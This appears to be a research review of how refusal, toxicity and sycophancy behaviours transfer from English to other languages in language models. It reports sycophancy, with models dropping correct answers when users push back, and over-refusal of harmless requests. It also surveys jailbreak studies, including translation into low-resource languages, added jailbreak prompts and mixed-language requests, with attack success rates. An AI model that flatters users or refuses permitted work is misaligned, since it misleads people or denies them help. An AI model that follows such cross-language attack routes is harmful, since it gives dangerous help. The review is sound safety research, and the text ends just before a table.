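Here *x* is the model's representation of the text so far. Each neuron *j* has a pattern *k_j* that it detects and a list of numbers *v_j* that it adds to the representation. The function σ converts how closely *x* matches *k_j* into an activation, which sets how much of *v_j* the neuron adds. Adding *v_j* makes certain next words more likely.

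The team used a toxicity classifier trained on English comments to find the 100 neurons most closely associated with toxic text. Of these, 36 were active on the toxic English prompts. Several of the 36 made words for the same concept more likely in many languages. Toxic prompts in many languages also activated them. When the team turned down these 36 of the model's 196,608 neurons by hand, the average toxicity score across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. English preference training also lowered these neurons' activations in every language. The training could therefore work across languages by suppressing a few neurons that the languages already shared. Sharing also has a drawback, because harmful fine-tuning in one language can weaken a model's good behaviour in others.

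Some languages benefited more than others, and Li and colleagues could partly predict which. They took 200 toxic prompts in English and another language and measured how often the model's representation of a prompt was closest to that of its own translation. Toxicity fell more in languages where this happened more often, with a correlation of 0.73. Romance and Germanic languages benefited most, and Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech least. Those four also had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data, so their smaller benefit could be due to their distance from English or to the shortage of text. If the shortage of text is the main factor, the pretraining mixture limits how much later training in English can change behaviour in other languages.

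None of the 17 languages is low-resource, because the toxicity classifier doesn't support such languages. The drop from 46.8 to 3.9 percent therefore doesn't show what would happen in Yoruba or Lao. Li and colleagues also note that earlier researchers found much weaker transfer when they trained models to refuse harmful requests.

### Skills for particular tasks

English training can teach a model a task in another language, but it can also damage a skill the model already had. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, found both effects in decision models, which are language models fine-tuned to give a probability for each possible answer to a question, such as which tool to use or whether a request is harmful. They fine-tuned Qwen3.8, a model with 27 billion parameters, on 24,000 English examples, with or without examples of four particular tasks. They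 then tested those tasks in Tamil:

| Task, tested in Tamil | No training data for the task | English training data for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 55.7% | 84.3% |
| Deciding when to call a tool | 70.7% | 91.3% |
| Judging whether a passage is relevant to a query (retrieval) | 93.7% | 67.0% |
| Recognising toxic text | 52.7% | 50.2% |

The gains in mathematics and tool use came without any Tamil examples. The retrieval result is worrying because Tamil accuracy fell by almost 27 points, far more than the variation between repeated runs, while English accuracy changed by less than 3. A developer who tested only in English would have missed the drop. Du and colleagues don't explain it, but the English examples may have taught the model a shortcut that doesn't work in Tamil. The English examples didn't improve toxicity detection in English either, so the toxicity result isn't a failure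 of transfer.

The team then replaced 2,000 of the 24,000 English examples with Tamil ones from other tasks, such as sorting texts by topic and recognising what a user wants. Tamil accuracy on those tasks rose by 7.9 points, from 71.6 to 79.5 percent. In runs without the English data for the four tasks in the table, the same replacement raised it by about 10 points. Mathematics and tool use hardly changed, and retrieval recovered only to 72.0 percent. A developer can therefore combine English data for the task with a little data in the target language, but has to check every task in that language afterwards.

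Fine-tuning did not fully make up for weak pretraining in Tamil. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.8 scored 21.4 points lower in Tamil than in English, compared with 3.9 points for Google's Gemma 4. After fine-tuning on 8,000 Tamil examples, Qwen's gap was still 11.9 points.

A model's confidence is also less reliable outside English. Across 25 published decision models, Du and colleagues chose a confidence threshold at which 95 percent of the accepted answers were correct in English. At the same threshold in Tamil, only 90 percent were correct, which is double the error rate. This matters for filters that block a request only when the model's confidence that the request is harmful exceeds a threshold.

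Adding a second language to the fine-tuning data can even improve results in English. Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026), in *English is Not All You Need*, ran 220 fine-tuning experiments on school mathematics and on calling software tools. Each language in a mixture contributed the same number of examples, translated from the same originals. These are the median gains from adding one language to English:

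| Language tested | Mathematics | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| English | +3.4 points | +0.9 points |
| The added language | +8.4 points | +9.3 points |
| Languages not in the mixture | +1.6 points | +3.4 points |

The bilingual mixtures had twice as many examples as the English one, so some of the gain could have come from extra training. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?*, held the number of examples constant. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training rewards correct solutions. The model averaged 55.8 percent across eleven languages after training on 2,000 English problems, and 57.9 percent after training on 1,000 English problems and their Russian translations. Translations of the same problems also helped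 more than different problems in the second language, which suggests that the model benefits from learning how the two languages correspond.

The training method may also matter. *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) reports that reasoning carries over better after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. On one exam, a model trained on German data scored 30.8 for generalisation to other languages with reinforcement learning and 8.0 with supervised fine-tuning. The paper attributes the difference to reinforcement learning teaching strategies that depend less on the training language. Yang and colleagues saw a similar pattern among published models, although those also differed in their data and starting points.

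### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Researchers often blame preference training, because people tend to prefer replies that agree with them. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured it in six models and 38 languages. In one example, a user has just started eating only meat and asks the model to confirm that plants are mostly toxic.

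Shah and colleagues wrote two replies to each prompt, one that agrees and one that disagrees or declines, and calculated the model's average loss per token on each. Averaging keeps a long reply from scoring worse merely because it is long. If the agreeing reply has the lower loss, meaning that the model assigns it a higher probability per token, the prompt counts as a case of sycophancy. The models didn't write the replies themselves because, in languages that a model handles badly, its text may be so garbled that a judge can't tell agreement from confusion. Scoring replies this way requires access to the model's probabilities, which ruled out most commercial models.

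| Model | 19 high-resource languages | 14 low-resource languages | 5 languages almost absent from fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

The last group includes Khmer, Lao and Burmese. Sarvam-M specialises in Indian languages, which make up most of the low-resource group, and it did as well in that group as in high-resource languages. The increase from the first group to the last was about the same for neutral topics as for dangerous ones such as illegal activities (18.2 and 19.8 points for Qwen).

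It's less clear that the models were really agreeing with the user. A model that understood nothing would choose between the two replies roughly at random and score around 50 percent, close to many of the highest figures. In the published examples, the agreeing reply also repeats more of the user's own words, which may make it easier to predict even for a model that barely understands the language. The results show that the preference for disagreeing, which is clear in high-resource languages, often fails to carry over, but not that the models have a stronger tendency to please speakers of Lao.

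Shah and colleagues attribute much of the problem to tokenizers, because the general-purpose models were more sycophantic in languages whose words the tokenizers split into more tokens. But those languages also tend to have less training text, so the correlation can't separate the two possible causes.

In *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026) asked three commercial models from 2024 about 353 opinions in six languages and had GPT-4o classify the replies. GPT-4o mini agreed with 160 of the opinions in Arabic, 63 in English and 37 in Portuguese. Claude 3.5 Haiku agreed with 73 in Arabic and 11 in English. Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed with the most in French (153) and the fewest in Portuguese (7). The prompts presented each opinion as a friend's, and agreement may simply reflect the stance a model takes in that language.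 The counts are therefore better evidence that stated opinions vary by language than that the models were being sycophantic.

Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, avoided this problem by using questions with a known answer. After the model answered, they challenged it without suggesting an alternative, for example by claiming that most people disagree, and counted how often it abandoned a correct answer. On questions about common misconceptions, Qwen 2.5 7B did so in 64 percent of cases in English and 10 percent in Japanese. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned correct answers about half the time in all six languages tested, and GPT-5.4 mini about a fifth of the time.

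So a model doesn't always behave best in English. If Qwen learned to give way mainly from English preference data, the habit may have carried over only partly, as good habits do. However, the rate in Chinese was only 22 percent, and Qwen's developer, Alibaba, presumably used plenty of Chinese data too. All six languages are well resourced, so these results don't contradict the rise that Shah and colleagues found elsewhere.

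Having the models reason step by step before answering lowered the rate by 13 to 33 points, depending on the model and the questions. Having them reason in English lowered it by 16 to 34 points. Because the reductions were similar, most of the benefit seems to come from the reasoning rather than the switch to English.

### Does transfer improve with model size?

Larger models seem to carry over instruction following and mathematics better, but there is little usable evidence on whether this holds for toxicity or sycophancy. Shimabucoro and colleagues found that, after English-only tuning, the smaller Aya model's instruction-following ratings were 0.63 points lower in the other languages than in English, while the larger model's were 0.36 points lower. In mathematics, adding other languages to the training data brought the smaller model's results about 23 percentage points closer to its English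 score. The larger model did nearly as well with English data alone.

Part of this may be because the larger model is better at everything, a difficulty Bajpai and colleagues also found with tests of facts and reasoning. The larger model's English rating was already 4.58 out of 5, which left little room for English to score further above the other languages.

Model size had less consistent effects in other experiments. Yang and colleagues gave two models the same English reinforcement learning. On a standard mathematics test, the model with 1.5 billion parameters gained more across languages than the one with 7 billion, but the larger model did better on harder competition problems. Dhaliwal and colleagues found clear interference between languages only in their smallest, 0.6-billion-parameter model, and only on tool calls, where accuracy slipped once the mixture included more than four or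 five languages. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes models trained in English, Spanish or Basque to grade other models' answers. The skill carried over between languages, but after fine-tuning, larger models were only slightly better, and not consistently.

The larger models improved less in the toxicity experiment, probably because Li and colleagues trained under 2 percent of the parameters in those models but all of the parameters in the smaller ones. Shah and colleagues conclude that training data matters more than model size for sycophancy. Their six models came from different developers, had at most 24 billion parameters and differed in training data as well as size, so the comparison can't rule out an effect of size.

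## How often models refuse harmful requests in different languages

Refusal is another behaviour that models learn largely from English examples. To measure how well it carries over to other languages, researchers give a model the same harmful requests in several languages and compare the attack success rates. They found large gaps in 2023. Some current models still have large gaps, while others have almost none.

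### The first measurements

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, put 520 harmful requests to GPT-4 in English and in machine translations into twelve other languages. They reported a success rate of 79 percent for low-resource languages combined, compared with less than 1 percent for English. The combined rate counts a request as a success if GPT-4 gave harmful help in at least one of four languages: Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. No single language came near 79 percent:

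| Language | Harmful help | Refusal | Unclear reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Thai | 10.4% | 86.0% | 3.7% |
| Hindi | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| Italian | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0% |

The four low-resource languages averaged 35 percent. The combined rate was 22 percent for four mid-resource languages, including Bengali and Thai, and 11 percent for four high-resource languages, including Hindi and Italian.

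If GPT-4's failures in the four low-resource languages had been unrelated, about 84 percent of requests would have got through in at least one of them. The actual figure was 79 percent, which suggests that different requests largely got through in different languages. The 79 percent is a fair measure of the risk from someone who keeps trying languages, but a single attempt succeeded only about 35 percent of the time.

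Hmong had the lowest refusal rate by far, yet GPT-4 gave harmful help in Hmong much less often than in Zulu. In most of its Hmong replies, GPT-4 neither refused nor gave harmful help. It repeated phrases, misread the request or merely translated it into English. Even the harmful replies in low-resource languages tended to be less detailed than those a popular jailbreak prompt (an instruction written to get around safeguards) produced in English. That prompt succeeded 56 percent of the time.

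Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, separated deliberate attackers from people who get harmful replies by accident, because they happen to write in a language where the safeguards are weak. Someone in distress who asks about self-harm in Bengali isn't trying to defeat anything. To represent such users, the team sent ChatGPT and GPT-4 315 plain requests, which native speakers had translated into nine languages. To represent attackers, they added an English jailbreak prompt to the same requests. The table gives the share of unsafe replies:

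| Language | ChatGPT, plain | GPT-4, plain | ChatGPT, with jailbreak | GPT-4, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 1.0% | 72.1% | 28.3% |
| Average of the nine others | 10.2% | 6.0% | 80.9% | 40.7% |
| At least one of the nine | 44.8% | 27.3% | 99.4% | 79.1% |

For plain requests, the share of unsafe responses was higher in languages with less text on the web. ChatGPT's rate was 4.3 percent in high-resource languages and 14.9 percent in low-resource ones, and GPT-4's rose from 3.6 to 10.2 percent. With the jailbreak prompt, the resource level made little difference, probably because the prompt itself caused most of the unsafe responses. Translating the jailbreak prompt as well as the request lowered ChatGPT's average unsafe rate from 80.9 to 58.7 percent, with the largest drop in low-resource languages. Deng and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT didn't fully understand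 the instruction in those languages.

For GPT-4, Yong and colleagues found 53 percent in Zulu, while Deng and colleagues found an average of 10 percent in low-resource languages. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of languages, since both studies used the same version of the model and got similar results in Bengali (13.3 and 12.7 percent). Deng and colleagues counted Bengali, Swahili and Javanese as low-resource, while Yong and colleagues put Bengali in the middle group and tested languages with far less text.

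### Sixty languages in 2026

A much broader test of open models appeared in October 2026. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, started from 200 requests in HarmBench, a standard English test set, and produced versions in 60 languages. They call the resulting collection MSafeTemp. Each request became a template in which a few words carry the harm, and different words in those places gave three kinds of prompt:

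- a translated request, with the same harmful intent as the original
- a locally adapted request, which refers to a group, event or institution from the country or culture concerned
- a harmless request with nearly the same wording, to measure over-refusal

A language model wrote these versions, and other models checked them. The first three columns of results below are attack success rates:

| Model | Original English | Translated | Locally adapted | Over-refusal |
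|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 31.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 25.1% |

In English, Olmo appeared as safe as Qwen and GPT-OSS. In translation, it gave unsafe help about one time in seven, while the other two stayed below 1 percent, so testing only in English would have missed the difference. Llama and Gemma, however, were less safe in English than in translation.

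The English figures are less precise than the others because each rests on only 200 requests. Olmo's measured rate is zero, but its true rate could be as high as about 1.5 percent, and Apertus-70B's 8.5 percent has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. The English requests also keep their original wording, whereas the translated ones have had the words that make them harmful changed, so some of the difference could come from the wording rather than the language. These two problems could not plausibly explain a jump as large as Olmo's, but they might explain the smaller differences.

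A second test checks these results with 500 other requests, translated into 44 languages. Nearly all of them are framed to get around safeguards. Apertus-70B's failure rate rose from 3.2 percent in English to 14.2 percent in translation, and Olmo's rose from 2.8 to 10.7 percent. Llama again did slightly worse in English, at 6.7 percent compared with 5.6 percent in translation. Gemma did worse in translation, at 3.2 percent compared with 0.8 percent in English, reversing its earlier result. The finding that Olmo and Apertus-70B are weaker outside English therefore looks reliable, while Gemma's result depends on the requests used.

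To adapt requests locally, Neuwinger and colleagues had a language model list relevant groups, organisations, events and sensitive concepts for nearly every language. Another model then selected the ones that made sense in each template. Only about 27 percent of the HarmBench templates passed this step, so the translated and locally adapted columns don't cover the same requests. When the comparison was restricted to matching requests, local references lowered the success rate for five of seven models but raised it for Apertus-8B.

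Some models achieve their low attack rates by refusing harmless requests too, as the over-refusal column shows. GPT-OSS-20B declined almost a third of the harmless requests, and the newer Apertus-8B gives far less unsafe help than its predecessor but refuses harmless requests more than twice as often. Qwen kept both rates low, although its over-refusal rose to 17 percent on the second set. These figures probably exaggerate the problem. When safety experts who speak the languages reviewed a sample, they agreed that a "harmless" request was harmless only 65 percent of the time. A model that refused the others would be counted as overcautious even if most people approved of its decisions.

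### African and South Asian languages

The average over 60 languages can hide poor results in a few of them. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AFRIGUARD*, looked closely at ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili, Wolof and Zulu. They used a language model to write scenarios for the countries concerned, with two harmful and two harmless prompts for each. Native speakers reviewed the scenarios, the labels and the translations. GPT-5.6 Sol then rated how well each model's replies handled the risk and how good their language was:

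| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.1 | 66.9 | 6.4 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The safety scores are ratings out of 100, not refusal rates, and they cover harmless prompts too. The judge comes from the same model family as the highest-scoring model, which may have raised that model's scores somewhat. Even so, the safety gap between English and the African languages ranges from 2 to 44 points, and the models with the worst language quality also have low safety scores.

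Many of the replies helped nobody only because they were garbled, incomplete or off the point, which Azime and colleagues call "incidental non-assistance". A test that counts only harmful help would record such replies as safe, even though the model may not have recognised the harm. GPT-OSS-20B gave unsafe help in 0.4 percent of cases across 60 languages in MSafeTemp, but its African-language replies in Azime and colleagues' study scored 6.4 out of 100 for quality. Some of its apparent safety in the weakest languages could come from being unable to write a usable answer. Its tendency to refuse harmless requests could also have lowered its safety score in Azime and colleagues' study, so the two results don't contradict each other.

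The filters that developers put around models also have trouble with these languages. Azime and colleagues tested several models built to label prompts as safe or unsafe. Nearly half scored 53 percent or less in the African languages on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Llama Guard mostly missed harmful prompts, while many of the others flagged too many harmless ones. Large general-purpose models did much better at the same task.

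*LSR* (Faruna, 2026) reports a steeper fall for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model refused about 90 percent of harmful requests in English, 55 percent in Yoruba, 50 percent in Igbo, 40 percent in Hausa and 35 percent in Igala, a Nigerian language with about 2 million speakers. The order roughly matches the amount of text available in each language, but the size of the fall is unreliable. Each language had only 14 requests, so a single request moves the rate by 7 points. The English requests were blunt, while the others were framed as stories, history or folklore, so the framing changed along with the language. The scoring program also looked for English refusal phrases such as "cannot assist", so it could count a polite refusal in Yoruba as compliance.

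In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) tested ten mostly older models on 500 prompts in 12 South Asian languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Odia and Nepali. The prompts, translated by native speakers, cover topics such as caste, religion, health and politics, and a quarter of them are harmless. GPT-4o labelled 1 percent of Grok 3's replies unsafe, 2.6 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's, 20.7 percent of GPT-4o mini's and 49.5 percent of Qwen 1.5's. These totals exclude English, so they don't measure the gap with English. The models gave more safe replies in Hindi and Marathi, and more refusals and hard-to-classify replies in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi.

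A weak model can answer too many harmful prompts and also refuse too many harmless ones. Mistral 7B gave unsafe replies to 45.5 percent of all prompts, yet in Punjabi it refused 61.6 percent of the harmless ones. This suggests it often failed to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also report that a prompt got the same label in all languages only 12.8 percent of the time, but elsewhere they give consistency rates between 58 and 85 percent for the individual models. These figures can't be averages of the same measure, so the 12.8 percent is a poor basis for comparing these models with others.

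### Requests that mix languages

Many people switch languages within a sentence, but most tests ignore this. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) split each of 190 harmful requests into the task the user sets the model and the harmful act it concerns. They wrote each part in English, Chinese or Spanish and kept the connecting words in English. They then compared how often a model refused when only the task was in Chinese or Spanish with how often it refused when only the harmful act was.

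Most of the differences were small. In both Chinese and Spanish, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 5.3 percentage points less often when the harmful act was the translated part. DeepSeek's model showed the same difference in Spanish but almost none in Chinese, and GPT-5.4-mini hardly changed in either language. Mistral Small 4 had the only large difference, 13.7 points in Spanish, which was also the only one of the eight comparisons to remain statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

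The position of the foreign words may not matter in itself. The description of the act is usually longer than the instruction, so translating it also puts more foreign text into the request. In Chinese, the translated descriptions were more than twice as long as the translated instructions. The results also cover only two languages, both with plenty of training data. They do show that a model can behave differently when a user mixes English and Spanish than when the request is in either language alone.

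### Results from a developer

Anthropic tests its Claude models for refusals in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that 94.7 percent of replies to harmful requests were harmless when the model ran without added instructions, and 99.5 percent when it had the standard instructions used on the company's chat site. The model refused none of the harmless requests without those instructions and 0.3 percent with them. Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards it uses in its products.

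Both figures combine all seven languages, so they could hide a weakness in one of them. If each language had the same number of requests, an average of 94.7 percent could mean 96 percent in six languages and 87 percent in the seventh. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, apparently had no such gap. According to *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for that model, 97.8 percent of its replies were harmless, with minimal differences between the same seven languages.

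None of the seven languages is as low-resource as Zulu or Igala, though Hindi probably comes closest. A model can be equally safe in seven major languages and much less safe in a smaller one, so Anthropic's results are compatible with those for the African languages.

### What distorts the figures

Translation errors might explain the differences between languages, because a bad translation may no longer express the harmful intent. Deng and colleagues tested this by replacing their human translations with machine translations. ChatGPT's average unsafe rate went from 10.2 to 11.2 percent, so translation quality hardly mattered in their nine languages. It may matter more in languages that machine translation handles badly. Some of the unclear replies in Hmong and Guarani could have been reasonable responses to unclear requests. Reviewers rated the MSafeTemp prompts 4.4 out of 5 for naturalness,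 but they covered only 11 of the 60 languages, with one or two reviewers for each.

Replies that neither refuse nor help cause more trouble, because attack success rates count them as safe while refusal rates count them as failures. GPT-4 failed to refuse 95 percent of harmful requests in Hmong but gave harmful help with 29 percent. Yong and colleagues avoided the problem by publishing the shares of replies that refused, helped or did neither, and Shen and colleagues also separated irrelevant replies from harmful ones in a 2024 study. The distinction also matters for future models. If a model is harmless in a language only because it writes that language badly, improving its language skills could make it more dangerous.

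Limiting the length of replies can also make answers unclear. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri cut replies off at 200 tokens, which hold less text in many South Asian languages than in English. An answer that stops halfway is harder to classify, which may explain part of the high share of ambiguous replies in Odia and Kannada. In a trial run by Zhou and colleagues, a limit of 1,024 tokens cut off 10 percent of one model's replies, and the share was higher for some language combinations than others, so they raised the limit to 4,096.

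Most of these studies use a language model as the judge, and judges agree much more often on whether a reply is a refusal than on whether it gives real help to someone planning harm. In the same trial run, two judges agreed on refusal for 98 percent of Gemini's replies, but one judged 6.4 percent of the replies unsafe and the other 17.4 percent. The second seems to have had a lower threshold for what counts as useful detail. In the main experiment, two people checked 185 replies. The judges matched their agreed labels on 182 and 183 replies for refusal, and on 178 and 177 for unsafe help.

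In *IndicSafe*, agreement between GPT-4o and human reviewers was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between the reviewers themselves was only slightly higher, at 0.67. Attack success rates are therefore hard to compare across studies that use different judges. A difference between two languages within one study is more trustworthy, as long as the judge is equally reliable in both. Neuwinger and colleagues had two judges from another model family re-score 5,000 replies, and the main results kept the same direction.

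The number of attempts also changes the result, as the combined rates from 2023 show. In the second MSafeTemp set, each template had up to five sets of harmful words. Testing only one set per template would have missed about half of the templates that could produce unsafe help. A low rate of unsafe answers from one attempt per request therefore doesn't mean that most requests would stay safe if their wording changed slightly.

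A test translated from English leaves out harms that English speakers rarely discuss. In *IndicSafe*, replies to a question about whether one caste is superior were unsafe in English and Hindi but safe or ambiguous in Odia, Telugu and Punjabi. An American test set might not include that question. Local references can also expose weaknesses that a general version misses. Neuwinger and colleagues compared general and local versions of requests that were otherwise worded the same. The two versions produced unsafe help about equally often, but fewer than half of the requests that produced it did so in both versions. The harm labels come from the English originals, so a request that names a local extremist group counts the same as a vaguer one, although an unsafe reply to it could do more damage.

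## Whether the pretraining mixture causes the safety gap

Models tend to refuse less reliably in languages with little pretraining text. But those languages also tend to have few safety examples, poor machine translation and less reliable judges, so the correlation alone can't show which of these is responsible. Researchers have proposed four explanations, and each predicts something different:

| Explanation | What should narrow the gap | What else should be true |
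|---|---|---|
| Too little pretraining text to understand requests | More pretraining text in the language, with the same safety training | The model also handles harmless requests badly, and safety examples in the language help little |
| Too little safety data in the language | Safety examples in the language, with the same pretraining | Languages with equal pretraining text differ if one has more safety data |
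| Weak links between the language and refusals learned in English | Training that connects the language to others in which the model already refuses | The model understands the request and registers the harm, but still answers |
| Measurement errors | Better translations and judges | The gap changes size or direction with the scoring method |

The explanations can overlap. A shortage of pretraining text in a language could weaken its link to English, and the mixture would then be the root cause of the safety gap even if the model understood every request. Developers most need to know whether they can close the gap after pretraining or have to change the mixture.

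### The argument that pretraining is to blame

The main argument for the pretraining explanation comes from Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*. They translated harmful English requests into nine high-resource languages and nine low-resource ones, including Hausa, Igbo, Maori and Urdu. They put these to GPT-4, translated the replies back into English, and had GPT-4 sort them into harmful replies, refusals and irrelevant text. Their "harmful rate" is

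harmful rate = harmful replies / (harmful replies + refusals)

GPT-4's reported harmful rate is about 35 percent in low-resource languages and 1 percent in high-resource ones. But the rates listed for the nine low-resource languages average 30 percent, from 25 percent in Mongolian to 38 percent in Igbo. The harmful rate also excludes irrelevant replies, which made up about a quarter of the low-resource total. With those included, GPT-4 gave harmful help on about 22 percent of low-resource requests.

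To find the cause, the team ran training experiments on the base version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which has had no safety training. They took a public English dataset of good and bad replies and machine-translated it, so that five high-resource and five low-resource languages had the same examples. They used it for supervised fine-tuning and, separately, for reinforcement learning. They also tested Meta's own chat version of Llama 2. In the table, "high" and "low" are the two groups of languages, and the last two columns come from multiplying the published rates for each language:

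| Llama 2 version | Harmful rate, high | Harmful rate, low | Relevant replies, high | Relevant replies, low | Harmful help, all requests, high | Harmful help, all requests, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.4% | 80.4% | 33.0% | 24.8% | 25% | 20% |
| Reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% | 33.8% | 23.6% | 22% | 18% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.4% | 70.6% | 37.8% | 28.2% | 22% | 20% |
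| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 90.8% | 36.8% | 32% | 21% |

The base model had almost the same harmful rate in both groups. Fine-tuning then lowered it by 20.0 percentage points in high-resource languages and 9.8 in low-resource ones. The reductions were 11.4 and 2.4 points for reinforcement learning, and 41.8 and 23.4 for Meta's version. (The paper prints larger reductions for the high-resource group, such as 23.0 instead of 20.0, because it subtracts from the low-resource starting point of 80.4.)

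Fine-tuning on safety data in a single language gave a similar result. English examples halved the harmful rate in English, from 86 to 43 percent, but barely changed it in the low-resource languages. Examples in Kamba, a language of Kenya, didn't help even in Kamba, where the rate went from 74 to 75 percent. Reinforcement learning failed partly because it relies on a reward model, a second model that scores replies. Given a good and a bad reply, the reward model scored the good one higher 63.3 percent of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4 percent in low-resource ones, which is no better than guessing.

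Shen and colleagues conclude that the gap probably comes from a shortage of pretraining text. The gap appears only after safety training, but it occurs even when every language has the same safety examples. They argue that this rules out a shortage of safety data as the cause.

### Problems with the argument

The similar harmful rates in the base model are little help in identifying the cause. Nobody had taught that model to refuse in any language, so under all four explanations it would comply about equally often in every language. The comparison does show that the gap emerges during later training, and newer work supports this. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared models with and without safety training and found that the training reduced usefulness more in most other languages than in English, and that many also gained less protection.

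The equal number of safety examples is better evidence, but the examples may not have been equally good in every language. A 1.3-billion-parameter translation model produced the training examples, the test requests and the English versions of the replies. If its Kamba was poor, the model being trained had little to learn from, however much Kamba its pretraining data contained. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that translation errors may have affected their measurements.

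The paper includes one experiment that changed the pretraining. It applied the same fine-tuning to ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further pretraining on multilingual text, and the harmful rate in low-resource languages fell from 70.6 to 68.2 percent. The paper presents this as evidence that more multilingual pretraining helps. But the rate in high-resource languages also fell by 2.4 points, from 57.4 to 55.0 percent, so the gap between the groups stayed at 13.2 points. The paper doesn't report how much text in each of the five low-resource languages the extra pretraining contained. The result therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from more text in those languages, but it doesn't support the claim that pretraining causes the gap.

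The last two columns of the table show that, as a share of all requests, every version of Llama 2 gave harmful help slightly less often in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Meta's chat version refused about 58 percent of requests in the high-resource languages but only 16 percent in the low-resource ones, where most of its other replies were irrelevant. It gave a relevant reply only 37 percent of the time in the low-resource languages, so it clearly had trouble with them, and a shortage of pretraining text is the obvious reason. The experiment therefore supports the view that Llama 2 understood too little to refuse properly, but it doesn't show that scarce text led the model to give more harmful help.

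Later authors have nevertheless treated the pretraining explanation as fairly settled. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, cites Shen and colleagues among the works that identify pretraining coverage as the main obstacle. Other obstacles it lists are too little preference data from native speakers and poor transfer of what the model has learned about safety.

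### Models with different mixtures

A large non-English share did not prevent a gap in Apertus, which has about 40 percent compared with Llama 3's 8 percent. When Neuwinger and colleagues put English requests through the same template process as the translated ones, the 8-billion-parameter Apertus gave unsafe help 5.5 percent of the time in English and 10.3 percent in other languages. The rates for Llama 3.1 8B were 9.9 and 15.9 percent, a gap of similar size. On their second set of requests, Apertus had a gap of about 5 points and Llama had none. Hernández-Cano and colleagues acknowledge that their own safety tests don't cover all the languages Apertus was trained on.

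This comparison can't isolate the effect of pretraining because the two models also had different safety training. Llama's smaller share still amounts to over a trillion tokens.

A comparison within Apertus is more informative, because it keeps the pretraining fixed. Neuwinger and colleagues took the base model and fine-tuned it on general instructions mixed with their own safety data in 44 languages:

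| Apertus 8B | Unsafe help, English | Unsafe help, other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15.6% | 14.2% |
| With its developers' post-training | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| Base model with the 44-language safety data | 3.8% | 3.3% |

The English figure for the base model is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 9.5 to 22.2 percent. But the same pretrained model had a safety gap after one kind of post-training and not after another, so the pretraining mixture didn't make the gap inevitable in Apertus. Shen and colleagues found the opposite with Llama 2. The results may differ because Apertus was pretrained on much more text in these languages, or because the newer safety data was better.

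### The same safety data in different models

Neuwinger and colleagues also gave the same kind of safety data to models with very different pretraining. Olmo 3, which its developers describe as an English-language model, is at one extreme and Apertus at the other. The table shows the developers' chat versions before and after fine-tuning on this data:

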